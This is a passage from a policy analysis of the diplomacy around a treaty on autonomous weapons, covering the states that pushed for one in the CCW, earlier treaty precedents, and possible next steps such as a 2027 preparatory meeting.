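The governments that led the push for a treaty have been more cautious. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. They made large concessions to keep the CCW talks going, so it would be awkward to abandon the talks at once. Their silence so far is weak evidence of what they will do. Norway announced its cluster-munition process on the last day of a failed conference, but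 Canada took about five months after the CCW's landmine protocol to announce its own landmine process.

The willing states would have experience to draw on. Of the seven states that proposed a one-year negotiation in the CCW, Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to the core groups behind all three earlier treaties. Belgium helped lead the landmine talks, New Zealand the cluster-munition talks and Brazil the nuclear talks.

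Governments have options between the CCW and an immediate, complete ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warns that "ban or bust" thinking can hide smaller steps that states already agree on. The seven could hold a preparatory meeting in 2027 while the expert group is still working. They could draft a ban on weapons that target people and ask Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine what each would need to join. If several of these producers showed interest, opponents in the CCW would know that a veto in 2028 might lead to a treaty they had no part in writing.
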